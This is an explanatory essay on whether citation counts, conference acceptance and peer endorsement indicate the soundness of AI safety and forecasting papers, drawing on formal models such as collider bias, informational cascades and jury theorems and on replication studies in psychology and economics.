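# Do Citations and Peer Approval Track Correctness in AI Forecasting and Safety Research?

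## What it means for reputation to track correctness

AI safety research studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. AI forecasting estimates when they will gain particular abilities and what will follow. Companies, funders and governments use papers from both fields to decide what to study, build or regulate, but most people who use a given paper cannot check it. A legislator's adviser who reads a famous forecast of AI progress, for example, may be unable to follow the mathematics or rerun the experiments, and cannot wait ten years to see how the forecast turns out. The adviser can see that hundreds of later papers cite it, that a leading conference accepted it, and that well-known researchers recommend it. These signs of reputation help only if papers that have them are right more often than papers that do not.

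A paper's citation count is the number of later works that list it as a reference. Peer approval is favourable judgement by other researchers, shown in review scores, acceptance, awards, endorsements or forum votes. A paper's reputation is mostly a mixture of the two.

### Four levels of correctness

A paper can be right or wrong at four levels. Its derivation is valid if each step follows from the stated assumptions. Its result holds if someone else gets the same result by reproduction (repeating the analysis on the same data) or replication (testing the same claim on new data). Its headline claim, the sentence readers remember from the title or abstract, may or may not follow from the result. Its prediction, if it makes one, may or may not come true. A paper is sound when its derivation is valid, its result holds and its headline claim follows from the result.

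Suppose a team tests an AI system on reviewing commercial contracts. The system handles 20% of the test contracts correctly in the first year and 40% in the second. The team correctly calculates that if the share doubles every year, it will reach 80% in the third. A second team repeats the tests with the same contracts and scoring and gets the same percentages, so the result replicates. But the paper's main claim is that law firms will halve their junior hiring within three years. This does not follow from the result, because the test contracts were short and tidy, and junior lawyers do much besides reviewing contracts. Three years later, law firms have halved their junior hiring because of a recession, so the prediction was correct even though the paper's argument for it was unsound.

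A sound forecast can also look like a mistake. If a forecaster has good grounds for giving each of many events a 70% chance, about three in ten of them will still fail to happen.

The levels also differ in how they can be checked. A careful reader can check a derivation from the text alone, but checking a result takes data, code and often expensive computing. Checking the headline claim requires judging how a set of test contracts relates to the work of a law firm, and competent people differ on that. The prediction can be checked only after time has passed. Reviewers who read a paper before publication therefore see mainly the derivation and a written account of the result, so even their honest, well-informed approval can leave open whether the result would replicate.

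### Tracking as a difference in rates

A signal such as acceptance tracks soundness if sound papers receive it more often than unsound papers do. The likelihood ratio, which is the rate among sound papers divided by the rate among unsound ones, measures how strongly the signal tracks soundness. Acceptance can track soundness even if reviewers reject many sound papers and accept many unsound ones.

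If 60% of 1,000 submitted papers are sound, and a conference accepts 40% of the sound papers and 25% of the unsound ones, it accepts 240 sound papers and 100 unsound ones. About 71% of the accepted papers are therefore sound, so a reader who knows nothing else about a paper should raise its chance of being sound from 60% to about 71% on learning that it was accepted. In odds, the reader starts at 1.5 to 1 and multiplies by the likelihood ratio, 0.40 / 0.25 = 1.6, to get 2.4 to 1, which is again about 71%. Rejection is weaker evidence. The conference rejects 360 sound papers and 300 unsound ones, so a rejected paper still has about a 55% chance of being sound.

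The table below keeps the 60% and the 40% fixed and changes only how often the conference accepts unsound papers.

| Unsound papers accepted | Likelihood ratio of acceptance | Chance an accepted paper is sound | Chance a rejected paper is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.0 | 86% | 50% |
| 25% | 1.6 | 71% | 55% |
| 35% | 1.14 | 63% | 58% |
| 40% | 1.0 | 60% | 60% |
| 50% | 0.8 | 55% | 64% |

The closer the acceptance rates for sound and unsound papers are, the less readers can learn about a paper's soundness from its acceptance. If both rates are 40%, the share of sound papers is the same among accepted papers as among submitted ones. Disagreement among reviewers brings the rates closer together, because decisions then depend more on which reviewers a paper gets and less on the paper itself. A preference for polish or ambition has the same effect if unsound papers are as polished or ambitious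 as sound ones. In the bottom row, reviewers prefer a quality that is more common in unsound papers, so acceptance is weak evidence against a paper's soundness.

A low acceptance rate does not show that a conference favors correct papers. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conferences, accept between 20% and 30% of submissions, according to *How much of ML research is about AI safety*. A conference that selective could still have a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning that it accepts correct and incorrect papers at the same rate.

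The starting share matters too. If only 30% of the papers on some topic are sound, an accepted paper has a 41% chance of being sound at a ratio of 1.6. Raising the chance from 60% to 95% would take a ratio of almost 13. Several weak signals can in principle match a strong one, and two independent signals with ratios of 1.6 each would raise the 60% to 79%. But acceptance, citations and endorsements are rarely independent. Researchers cite some papers partly because a good conference accepted them, and the citation then repeats information the reader already had.

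### What a citation count mixes together

Each citation adds one to a paper's citation count, whether the researcher is crediting it as the source of a method, listing it among ten papers in an introduction to show that a topic exists, or refuting it.

Citation counts measure influence only if each citing author took a method or a finding from the cited work and used it, which Bornmann and Leibel (2025) call knowledge flow in *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias*. The evidence they collect suggests that a large share of citations do not meet this condition. Earlier studies classed up to 50% of citations as perfunctory and up to 40% as persuasive, meaning that the author cited the work to support a case already made. Teplitskiy and colleagues surveyed 9,380 authors in 15 fields about 17,154 of their citations and found that 54% had little or no influence on the person citing.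 Estimates of the share of citations with outright errors, such as a reference that does not support the sentence citing it, range from 5% to 40%, with most between 10% and 20%.

Bornmann and Leibel also distinguish noise, the random variation in what authors cite, from bias, a systematic tendency to cite some kinds of work over others. Some noise should average out once a paper has hundreds of citations, but bias does not. For example, medical authors prefer to cite studies with statistically significant results, which can make a treatment look better to readers than it is.

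Even a perfect measure of influence would not measure correctness. An author can build on a paper's finding in good faith and reach a wrong conclusion because the finding was wrong. Citations indicate soundness only to the extent that citing authors check what they cite or hear about faults that others find, and authors can keep citing a paper after replications fail. If more than half of citations hardly influenced the authors who made them, most of the rest probably weren't checked carefully.

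### How safety and forecasting papers reach readers

Conference reviewers never see most forecasting work. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify the 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 onwards, based on their titles and abstracts. It labelled 2,328 as AI safety papers. Their share of acceptances rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, not yet counting that year's NeurIPS. Of the safety papers, 657 were on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, and eight were on strategy and forecasting. The boundaries between such categories are fuzzy, but redrawing them is very unlikely to bring the strategy and forecasting count into the hundreds.

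Conferences that review papers do so in batches on a fixed timetable, often recruiting reviewers from among the people who submitted papers. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a new journal for research on making AI systems act as people intend, call this pool restricted, rushed and weakly motivated. Their journal competes with conferences, but Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a similar complaint, describing overworked academics who hand their reviews to ChatGPT. Workshops, the smaller meetings that often accompany a conference, screen papers even less strictly.

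Authors post preprints on public repositories, chiefly arXiv, as soon as they finish writing, without waiting for peer review. In machine learning, most interested readers have seen an important paper long before it is presented at a conference. The main argument for preprints is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time at the frontier of AI. Preprints are also used to inform policy. In public comments to AI regulators, 64.1% of businesses' citations of their own work were to preprints, compared with 38.5% for universities, according to *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026). The business figure comes from only 117 self-citations in an exploratory analysis, but the gap is wide enough to take seriously.

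AI companies publish their own reports, and their internal review can serve purposes other than accuracy. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that a large staff of policy, communications and legal people combed papers for unflattering implications, and that most comments from outside the research team concerned appearances. This is one anonymous account of one company, but if it is accurate, company review filters papers by their conclusions. That is worse for readers than no filter, because the published papers are no longer a fair sample of what the researchers found. Company reports also make citation counts harder to compare. A commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot*, comparing safety research across companies, noted that Anthropic does not use arXiv and that this affects its citation counts.

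Non-profit institutes and think tanks publish reports under their own names, and readers have to find out who checked each one. The Alignment Journal's founders class such technical reports, along with preprints and forum posts, as informally reviewed work. The main forums are LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, where researchers post arguments and results and other members vote and comment, often within days. To join the Alignment Forum, people must earn the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. A few popular pieces attract deep criticism there, but expert review of the others is often thin or missing. When a post has long, competent objections and replies to them, these help a reader judge it much more than its vote total does.

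The Alignment Journal began inviting its first submissions in 2026. Its acceptance criteria list correctness separately from insight and value, and require authors to give each caveat the prominence its seriousness warrants. The founders plan to pay reviewers, probably $500 to $2,000 a paper, and to have a reviewer write a public abstract of each accepted paper that describes its strengths and weaknesses. Knowing the reviewers' doubts would often help readers more than knowing only that the paper was accepted, because an accept-or-reject decision reduces everything the reviewers learned to one signal with one likelihood ratio.

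### The congressional letter of 2023

Members of the House Science Committee questioned the quality of this literature when NIST, the US standards agency, was setting up a government AI Safety Institute and planning to fund outside research. Three Democrats and three Republicans wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, on 14 December 2023, according to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), an announcement from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office. They wrote that findings in the AI safety community are "often self-referential" and miss the improvement that comes from revising work after expert criticism. They also complained of groups that "hide behind secrecy", according to the news report *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. A footnote gave the example of a report on AI and biosecurity from the think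 tank RAND that had not gone through academic peer review.

NIST's public response addressed only procedure. A spokesperson said the agency was exploring a competitive process for research partnerships and had made no decisions, and AIPressRoom reported its promise to respond "through the appropriate channels". RAND did not answer reporters' questions about a partnership. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024), a reply from inside the field, quotes the passage with approval and argues that alignment research rests partly on confused ideas, including one that had led Turner to spend thousands of hours on theorems about power-seeking AI.

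Turner's agreement is not evidence of how common the problem is. Self-reference also doesn't make a finding wrong, since every specialty cites itself. But people who share an assumption may cite an unsound paper built on it as readily as a sound one, and then the two rates converge. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes a community where this could happen, because its forums, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions all reinforce one another. Testing the charge would require measuring the share of safety papers' references that go to other safety papers and comparing it with the equivalent share in other young fields of similar size.

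The bibliometric studies of AI safety describe the field's growth and collaborations but don't test whether reputation tracks correctness. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) charted the growth of research activity since 2015. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analysed 6,442 conference papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within AI safety or within AI ethics, the neighbouring field that concentrates on present harms such as bias. Roytburg and Miller chose to study co-authorship because they considered citations a noisy and imperfect sign of how researchers receive one another's ideas. *What holds AI safety together*, a study by doctoral students, mapped 200 well-known safety papers and found the large AI companies comparatively insular. The students also decided against using citations, because they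 saw no convincing way to adjust for a paper's age and because a citation can be praise or criticism.

In *AI safety*, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research data project, reports that safety articles from 2019 to 2024 averaged 99.7 citations with a Microsoft author, 45 with an IBM author, 90.3 with a Carnegie Mellon University author and 27.5 with a Technical University of Munich author. Across AI research as a whole, papers funded by large technology companies draw more citations and are more insular in what they cite, according to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025). Better work or greater visibility could explain such gaps, and neither set of figures measures soundness. The boundary of the field is also a choice. ETO had to write its own definition because no authoritative one existed, according to its *How we define AI safety tools*.

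There is a little direct evidence on the lawmakers' other charge, the lack of revision after expert criticism. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Nine of the ten discussed their own limitations in some substance. Only one person coded the papers, and with a sample of ten, the 95% confidence interval for the share citing independent verification runs from zero to 27.8%. The measure also misses any check made after a paper came out.

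## Models of how approval and correctness diverge

Approval can be a poor guide to soundness even when every judge is honest and right more often than wrong. Four formal models, from statistics, economics, political theory and the study of cultural evolution, describe how this happens. They were not developed with AI papers in mind, and a model can establish only that a mechanism works under its assumptions. How much each mechanism matters in AI research has to be measured.

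### Selection on interest and soundness

Reviewers want papers to be both newsworthy and trustworthy, and may accept a paper that is weak in one if it is strong in the other. *The Haunted DAG & The Causal Terror* (McElreath, 2020), a chapter of a statistics textbook, points out that this alone can make the most newsworthy published studies the least trustworthy. The model assumes that the two qualities are unrelated among submitted papers, and that reviewers accept a paper when its combined score on both passes a threshold.

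Suppose authors submit 1,600 papers, each scored from 1 to 4 for interest and from 1 to 4 for soundness, with 100 papers for each of the 16 possible pairs of scores. Reviewers accept every paper whose two scores add up to at least 6.

| Interest | Papers submitted | Their average soundness | Papers accepted | Their average soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 2.5 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 400 | 2.5 | 100 | 4.0 |
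| 3 | 400 | 2.5 | 200 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 400 | 2.5 | 300 | 3.0 |

A rather dull paper is accepted only if it is extremely sound, while a fascinating one needs a soundness score of just 2. Soundness and excitement are uncorrelated among submitted papers but have a correlation of −0.5 among accepted ones. Accepted papers are still sounder on average, scoring 3.3 compared with 2.0 for rejected ones. But readers who pick out the most exciting accepted papers will tend to pick less sound ones. If researchers also cite those papers most, less sound papers will receive more citations, which is one possible explanation for the finding that nonreplicable papers are cited more.

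Stricter selection strengthens the negative correlation between the two qualities. In the chapter's simulation, a funder picks the top 10% of 200 proposals, and the correlation among the winners is −0.77. That figure is noisy because there are only 20 winners, but the same assumptions give about −0.71 in a large sample, and about −0.6 at the 20% to 30% acceptance rates of the leading machine learning conferences. A negative correlation can appear even when the two qualities start out positively correlated, as they might if good researchers tend to be good at both. A script that McElreath (2017) posted online starts with a correlation of 0.25 between rigour and innovation, and the expected correlation among the top 10% of papers is about −0.56.

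The effect disappears if reviewers combine the two qualities so that each multiplies the chance of acceptance by a factor that does not depend on the other. *Relationship between Collider Bias and Interactions on the Log-Additive Scale* (Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues, 2023) models the logarithm of the chance of acceptance as δ0 + δ1X + δ2Y + δ3XY, where X and Y are the two qualities. It proves that, in several standard statistical models, selection distorts the association between X and Y in proportion to δ3. When the two factors are independent in this way, δ3 is zero and there is no distortion.

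For example, suppose a journal receives equal numbers of papers that are sound and interesting, only sound, only interesting, and neither. Reviewers accept 5% of the papers that are neither and 20% of those that are only sound or only interesting. If they accept 35% of the papers that are both, each merit adds 15 percentage points to the chance of acceptance. Then 80% of the accepted dull papers are sound, but only 64% of the accepted interesting ones are. If they instead accept 80% of the papers that are both, each merit multiplies the chance by four, and 80% of the accepted papers in each group are sound. A journal with separate pass marks for soundness and interest also meets the condition, because interest cannot then make up for an error. The Alignment Journal's separate criterion for correctness would work this way only if its reviewers enforce it however interesting the paper is.

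### Judges who see earlier verdicts

Many people who endorse a paper already know who else has praised it. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that such judges can fall into an informational cascade, in which they rationally ignore their own opinion of the paper.

In a simple version, a paper is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and judges approve or reject it one after another. Each judge sees the earlier verdicts but not the reasons for them, and forms a private impression that is right 70% of the time. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the judge follows their own impression.

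The first two judges therefore vote according to their own impressions. If both approve, the third judge knows that both had favourable impressions, and approves even if their own is unfavourable, because it is outnumbered two to one. Since the third judge would have approved either way, that vote gives the fourth judge no new information, so the fourth and all later judges approve too. If the first two judges disagree, their votes cancel out and the third judge is in the same position as the first.

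For an unsound paper, the chance that the first two judges both wrongly approve is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and the chance that both rightly reject it is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. In the remaining 42% of cases they split and the process restarts. The chance that the cascade is wrong is therefore 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%. A reader who sees a hundred approvals in a row should still think there is a 16% chance that the paper is unsound, because every approval after the second is equally likely whether or not the paper is sound. Ten independent approvals would put the odds of soundness at almost 4,800 to 1.

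Bikhchandani and colleagues assumed that a judge with balanced evidence tosses a coin. This makes the second verdict less informative, and about 25% of cascades are wrong, which is not much lower than the 30% error rate of one judge working alone. The most accurate judge can make matters worse by voting first, because all the others then copy that single verdict. Bikhchandani and colleagues expected the spread of scientific theories to depend in the same way on the reputation of early supporters, because even most physicists cannot carefully examine the evidence for all the major theories.

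Cascades rest on so little information that one public finding about as informative as a single judge's impression can break them. With judges who are 75% accurate, the chance that a correct cascade is under way by the thousandth judge is 81%. It rises to 86% if an average of one such finding comes out along the way, and to 98% with an average of ten. A well-informed judge who arrives late can also break a cascade, and judges who can see each other's impressions eventually correct a mistake.

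On a forum, written objections can therefore break a cascade that votes alone would prolong. Conference reviewers who write their reviews separately avoid copying each other, but they may already know how people received the preprint. Real judges may give other people's verdicts more or less weight than the model assumes, and experiments on herding can test this.

### Juries with shared evidence

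If judges do not copy one another, having more of them should help. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave the classic argument in 1785. His jury theorem assumes that each judge has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that the judges are right or wrong independently of one another. The majority's chance of being right then rises toward 100% as the number of judges grows.

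*Jury Theorems for Peer Review* (Arvan, Bright and Heesen, 2025) uses this result to argue that open reviews by many readers would sort papers better than a journal's one to three referees. If each judge is right just 51% of the time, a jury of 100 reaches the wrong verdict 38% of the time and ties another 8%. A jury of 100,000 is wrong about once in 10 billion verdicts. No paper has that many reviewers, but five are still better than three. Open review could add reviewers without extra work by keeping the reviews from journals that rejected the paper, which the next journal normally ignores.

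However, these reviewers judge quality, which is not the same as soundness. Arvan and colleagues accept that reviewers may rightly give a low rating to a perfectly executed paper on a trivial topic. A large jury could therefore judge quality very reliably and still give a high rating to a paper with errors because it is interesting.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that judges who never communicate may also fail to be independent, because shared evidence, concepts and methods make their errors coincide. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that many expert panels are in this position. A paper's reviewers are too, since they mostly read the same account of the same experiment, written by its authors. Under somewhat more realistic assumptions than Condorcet's, a very large jury's chance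 of being right is the chance that the shared evidence favors the correct answer, plus half the chance that it favors neither answer.

The table compares independent judges, who are each right 70% of the time, with judges who share evidence. The shared evidence is good for five papers in six, where each judge is right 80% of the time, and misleading for the sixth, where each is right only 20% of the time. Their average accuracy is therefore also 70%.

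| Number of judges | Majority right, independent judges | Majority right, shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% |
| 11 | 92% | 83% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 83% |

When judges share evidence, adding more than about 11 of them does almost nothing for the majority's accuracy. Deference can be worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions a model in which each judge copies an opinion leader with some probability. If everyone is 70% accurate and copies the leader at least 29% of the time, fewer than half of a large crowd will be right whenever the leader is wrong (0.71 × 0.70 is just under 0.50). The crowd's majority is then exactly as reliable as its leader. A research field in which a few prominent people shape opinion may reach that point without much deference.

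If judges are wrong more often than right about some kind of paper, a larger jury is more likely to be wrong about it. *Crowd-sourced peer review* (Muller, 2025) replies to Arvan and colleagues with a model in which established researchers favour work consistent with their own. In this model, the chance that a revolutionary idea gets published falls towards zero as the jury grows. By the same logic, a large group that shares a false assumption could reliably approve unsound papers built on it.

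Arvan and colleagues answer that academics are trained to challenge one another, and that judges can defer to others to some extent without losing the benefit of having many judges. They also point out that prediction markets on whether studies will replicate, where researchers can see how others are betting, have done at least as well as surveys of researchers' private opinions. This is good evidence that seeing other opinions need not ruin a group's judgement. It is weaker evidence that shared training and shared sources do no harm, because they affect the surveys as much as the markets.

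### Careless methods that spread

*The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) models how rewards for publishing could change the supply of papers, which the models so far take as given. It simulates 100 laboratories that each have their own methods and never cheat or try to game the system. At every step, one of the older laboratories closes, and a new one copies, with small random changes, the methods of a laboratory that has earned a lot from publications.

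One in ten of the new hypotheses the laboratories test is true. The laboratories can publish only positive results on new hypotheses. A laboratory's power, W, is its chance of getting a positive result when a hypothesis is true, and its effort, e, runs from 1 to 100. The chance of a positive result when the hypothesis is false is W / (1 + (1 − W)e). More effort therefore makes false positives less likely, but it also slows the work.

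With the starting values, a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, the false positive rate is 5% and about 36% of published new findings are false. With an effort of 1, the lowest level, the false positive rate is 67% and about 88% of the findings are false. A true hypothesis is 16 times as likely as a false one to be published at the starting effort, but only 1.2 times as likely at the lowest. Yet a laboratory at the lowest effort publishes almost nine times as many new findings, because it works faster and more of its tests come out positive. In the simulation, effort fell over time and false discoveries rose.

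In Smaldino and McElreath's model, a laboratory lost 100 times what it had gained from a finding if the finding failed to replicate. Even when half of all studies were replications, replication only slowed the decline in effort, which still reached its minimum. Some careless laboratories escaped being checked, and these published the most and had the most imitators.

Smaldino and McElreath (2023) issued a correction to *The natural selection of bad science*. Because of a coding mistake, the simulation in which laboratories could evolve their own replication rates did not match the model the paper described. They say their conclusions stand, and the mistake should not affect the runs with a fixed replication rate. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* describes how a separate team rebuilt the model without the original authors' help, and notes that numerous publications had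 relied on the findings. Despite those citations, the mistake went uncorrected for seven years.

The model depends on careless work being rewarded more than careful work. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* considers remedies, including publishing negative results and registered reports, in which reviewers approve a study's plan before anyone knows its results. If every result in the original model were publishable and equally rewarded, the careless laboratory would publish 1.6 times as much as the careful one, instead of almost nine times as much. The remaining advantage would come entirely from speed, so removing it would require rewarding something other than the number of results.

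The evidence that real fields work this way is suggestive. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. The average chance of detecting a small effect was 24%, with no sign of improvement despite decades of warnings. Persistently low power fits their model, but it could also arise if researchers were simply responding to incentives. AI safety organisations that don't hire on publication counts would face less of this pressure.

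### When use tests a result

Citations should still carry information about soundness, because researchers who build on a result often find out whether it works. If a training method does not improve models, the engineers who adopt it will notice, and they have more reason to care than a reviewer does. They also produce new evidence by trying the method on their own data instead of rereading the original paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, independently generated evidence, such as several doctors each running their own test on one patient, may be the only case in which a very large group could become infallible. Published reports of success and failure are also the kind of public information that breaks wrong cascades.

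A few attempts to build on a result can provide strong evidence about whether it is sound. Suppose that such attempts work 90% of the time if the result is sound, and appear to work 30% of the time if it is unsound. Each independent success then has a likelihood ratio of 3, so three successes would raise a 60% chance that the result is sound to about 98%.

Sound and unsound papers can have similar citation counts. Suppose 100 researchers are interested in a paper. 80 mention it in passing, and 20 try to build on it. If the result is sound, 18 of the 20 succeed, and if it is unsound, six appear to. If those who fail drop the subject, the sound paper gets 98 citations and the unsound one 86. If they instead publish their failures and cite the paper, it gets 100 citations in either case. A reader therefore needs to know how many researchers tried to build on the result and how their attempts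 turned out.

The argument is strongest for methods, software and measurements, because their failures show up quickly. It is much weaker for headline claims and long-range predictions. An author who assumes a date for advanced AI from an earlier forecast does not learn from this whether the date is right, so hundreds of papers could cite the forecast without testing it.

### Predictions that could be tested

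If conferences select papers for both interest and soundness, the two should be more negatively correlated among accepted papers than among all submissions, and the gap should be larger at more selective conferences. Testing this requires scores for rejected papers too. The cascade model predicts that showing judges a randomly chosen early verdict will change the final verdict on the same paper, and that hiding early verdicts will make the total vote more accurate.

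According to the jury models, adding reviewers should improve accuracy quickly at first and then stop helping. Accuracy should level off lower when the reviewers share training and sources, so a competent outsider should then improve it more than another insider would. The evolutionary model predicts that false findings become more common over time where careers depend on the number of positive results, and that findings from the most productive laboratories replicate less often. Both effects should be weaker where negative results earn similar rewards.

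If using a result tests it, the number of successful independent uses should predict replication better than the total number of citations. Citation totals should be most informative for methods that fail visibly, and least informative for forecasts whose dates have not arrived.

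## Citation counts compared with replication results

Several large projects have repeated published experiments with new data, so researchers can compare a paper's citation count with whether its result replicated. Nearly all of this evidence comes from psychology, economics and related fields. Replication tests whether a result holds up, but it provides little evidence about whether a paper's headline claims follow from that result.

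### The gap of 153 citations

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, compared the citation counts of 80 papers from three replication projects. One project covered leading psychology journals, one covered two top economics journals, and one covered social science experiments in *Nature* and *Science*. A replication succeeded if it found an effect in the same direction as the original with a P value of 0.05 or lower. (The P value is the chance of a result at least that strong if there were no real effect.)

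| Project | Papers compared | Replicated | Failed to replicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 41 | 16 | 25 |
| Economics | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 13 | 8 |
| Total | 80 | 40 | 40 |

By the end of 2019, papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than papers that replicated, or almost 16 more per year, after adjusting for the replication project they came from. The gap hardly changed when Serra-Garcia and Gneezy controlled for the field, the number and seniority of authors, the share of male authors, the experiment's location and language, and whether it was run online.

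The gap was widest in *Nature* and *Science*, at about 300 citations. This is partly because papers in those two journals received around 40 citations a year, compared with three to six in the psychology journals, so the same proportional difference means a much larger gap in citations.

Press coverage misreported a difference of 153 citations as a multiple. UC San Diego's own press release, *A New Replication Crisis*, said that papers that cannot be replicated "are cited 153 times more". ScienceAlert made this "153 times more likely to be cited", and Horizons' *Non-replicable work is gaining more citations* (2021) wrote "over 150 times more often". The statistician Andrew Gelman pointed out the mistake in a blog post, *nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024), and suggested reporting a ratio instead. If the papers that replicated had averaged 300 citations,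 for example, the others would have averaged 453, about 1.5 times as many. A multiple of 153 would have meant an average of 45,900.

Counting only citations from influential papers would not have helped much in identifying which findings replicate. Across 20,252 citing papers, those that cited a finding that failed to replicate had 25.6 citations of their own on average, compared with 23.7 for those that cited a finding that replicated, a difference chance could easily explain. Papers citing findings that replicated were 6.1 percentage points more likely to appear in an indexed journal.

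### How far the objections reach

The widest gap is based on eight papers that failed to replicate and 13 that replicated. Citation counts are highly skewed, so one or two famous papers can move the average of a group that small. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found no significant difference between the three projects, but a test with so few papers could easily miss one. In the psychology project alone, they found a small gap that was not significant. The overall result therefore depends heavily on the 39 papers from economics, *Nature* and *Science*.

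Carol Ting, whose letter prompted Gelman's post, objected to sorting papers into replicable and nonreplicable by a single P value. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) supports her objection. In simulations with typical sample sizes, the standard methods were unreliable for judging from one original study and one replication whether the replication had succeeded.

Sorting errors unrelated to citations would shrink a real gap, though, not create one. If one in five papers in each group of 40 were in the wrong group, a true gap of 255 citations would appear as 153. The objection is stronger if the errors are related to citations, for instance if famous experiments are unusually hard to repeat faithfully.

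Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also tried two measures that don't classify each replication as a success or failure, and both gave results in the same direction as the main comparison. The first was the size of the effect in the replication relative to the original. A paper whose effect replicated at full size had 85 fewer citations than one whose effect vanished, but the P value was 0.057, so this is weaker evidence than the main comparison. The second was the price in a prediction market where researchers had bet on each replication beforehand. Papers that these researchers expected to fail had more citations, with a P value of 0.007.

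A commenter on Gelman's post suggested that people who run replications may choose papers that are both famous and doubtful, which would produce the pattern by selection. This is mostly not a problem for the three projects, because they aimed to cover all the experimental papers that certain journals published in a given period. But the journals had already selected those papers for interest and soundness, which could by itself produce a negative link between citations and replication.

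Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers lower their standards when a result is interesting, but say they cannot test this with their data. Another commenter offered an explanation that doesn't depend on reviewers lowering their standards, which is that surprising results are more likely to be flukes and also attract more attention.

### Larger samples and journal rank

Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, used much more data, almost all from psychology and neuroscience. They compared citations and journal impact factor (roughly, the average number of citations a journal's recent papers receive) with three measures of quality.

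The first measure was accuracy in reporting statistics. A program called statcheck recalculated the P values in 45,144 articles from the other reported statistics. In 12.6% of the articles, at least one recalculated value fell on the other side of the 0.05 threshold from the published one. Most of these errors made non-significant results appear significant. The articles reported 4.76% of non-significant results as significant, but only 0.32% of significant results as non-significant. The second measure was the strength of the statistical evidence behind 299,316 significant results, and the third was the outcome of 190 replication attempts, of which 80 succeeded.

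The table gives the estimated effect of each signal with the other held fixed, along with a 95% interval. The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the data are under a model with an effect than under a model without one, so values below 1 favour no effect. The three rows use different scales, so only the signs of the estimates can be compared.

| Measure of quality | Citations | Bayes factor | Impact factor | Bayes factor |
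|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting errors | −0.008 (−0.030 to 0.015) | 1/1000 | −0.210 (−0.280 to −0.139) | 598 |
| Strength of evidence | −0.004 (−0.008 to −0.0001) | 1/500 | −0.033 (−0.046 to −0.021) | 61 |
| Successful replication | 0.237 (−0.010 to 0.490) | 1/13 | −0.822 (−1.433 to −0.255) | 1.5 |

Articles in higher-impact journals had fewer reporting errors. The rate fell from about four per 100 tests to just under two, with nearly all of the drop between impact factors of zero and two. But these articles had slightly weaker statistical evidence, and their results seemed less likely to replicate. On the central estimate, doubling the impact factor would lower the chance of replication from 42% to about 29%, but the Bayes factor was 1.5, which is close to no evidence either way.

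Citations had almost no relation to reporting errors after adjusting for year, field and number of tests. Without those adjustments, which a reader glancing at a citation count doesn't make, articles with errors averaged 52.1 citations and articles without them averaged 46.8. That difference is tiny compared with the standard deviation within each group, which is about 100.

A Bayes factor of 1/13 makes the replication result look more settled than it is. When Dougherty and Horne used citations without the other two signals, impact factor and number of authors, the estimate was 0.068, with an interval from −0.141 to 0.281. If an average paper has a 42% chance of replicating, a paper with ten times as many citations has about a 46% chance by this estimate, and the interval corresponds to a range of 34% to 58%. With the other signals held fixed, the central estimate is 56%. The 190 replications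 therefore rule out a very strong link between citations and replication, but not a modestly useful one.

These results conflict less with Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's than they appear to. Dougherty and Horne's replications came from psychology, where Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had also found a small citation gap. The two studies are also not independent tests, because they share many papers from the same project of 100 psychology replications.

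Few psychology studies have been replicated, so Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023), in *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers*, trained a machine learning model on the texts of replicated studies and used it to score the likely replicability of more than 14,000 papers. A paper's own citations were unrelated to its score, but authors with more career publications and citations had higher-scoring papers, and papers that got more media attention scored lower. A reply, *replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, found duplicate papers in the training data and scores that varied with writing style. The model may partly be recognising how experienced authors write, so the finding about authors' careers needs confirming with actual replications.

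*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) used AI to reanalyse published claims based on natural experiments, which are events, such as a change in the law, that affect some firms and not others. Among papers that used the same event, journal rank did not significantly predict how well a claim held up. Stronger published statistics did, and so did the availability of the authors' materials, such as code, which was associated with a probability of reproduction 45 percentage points higher.

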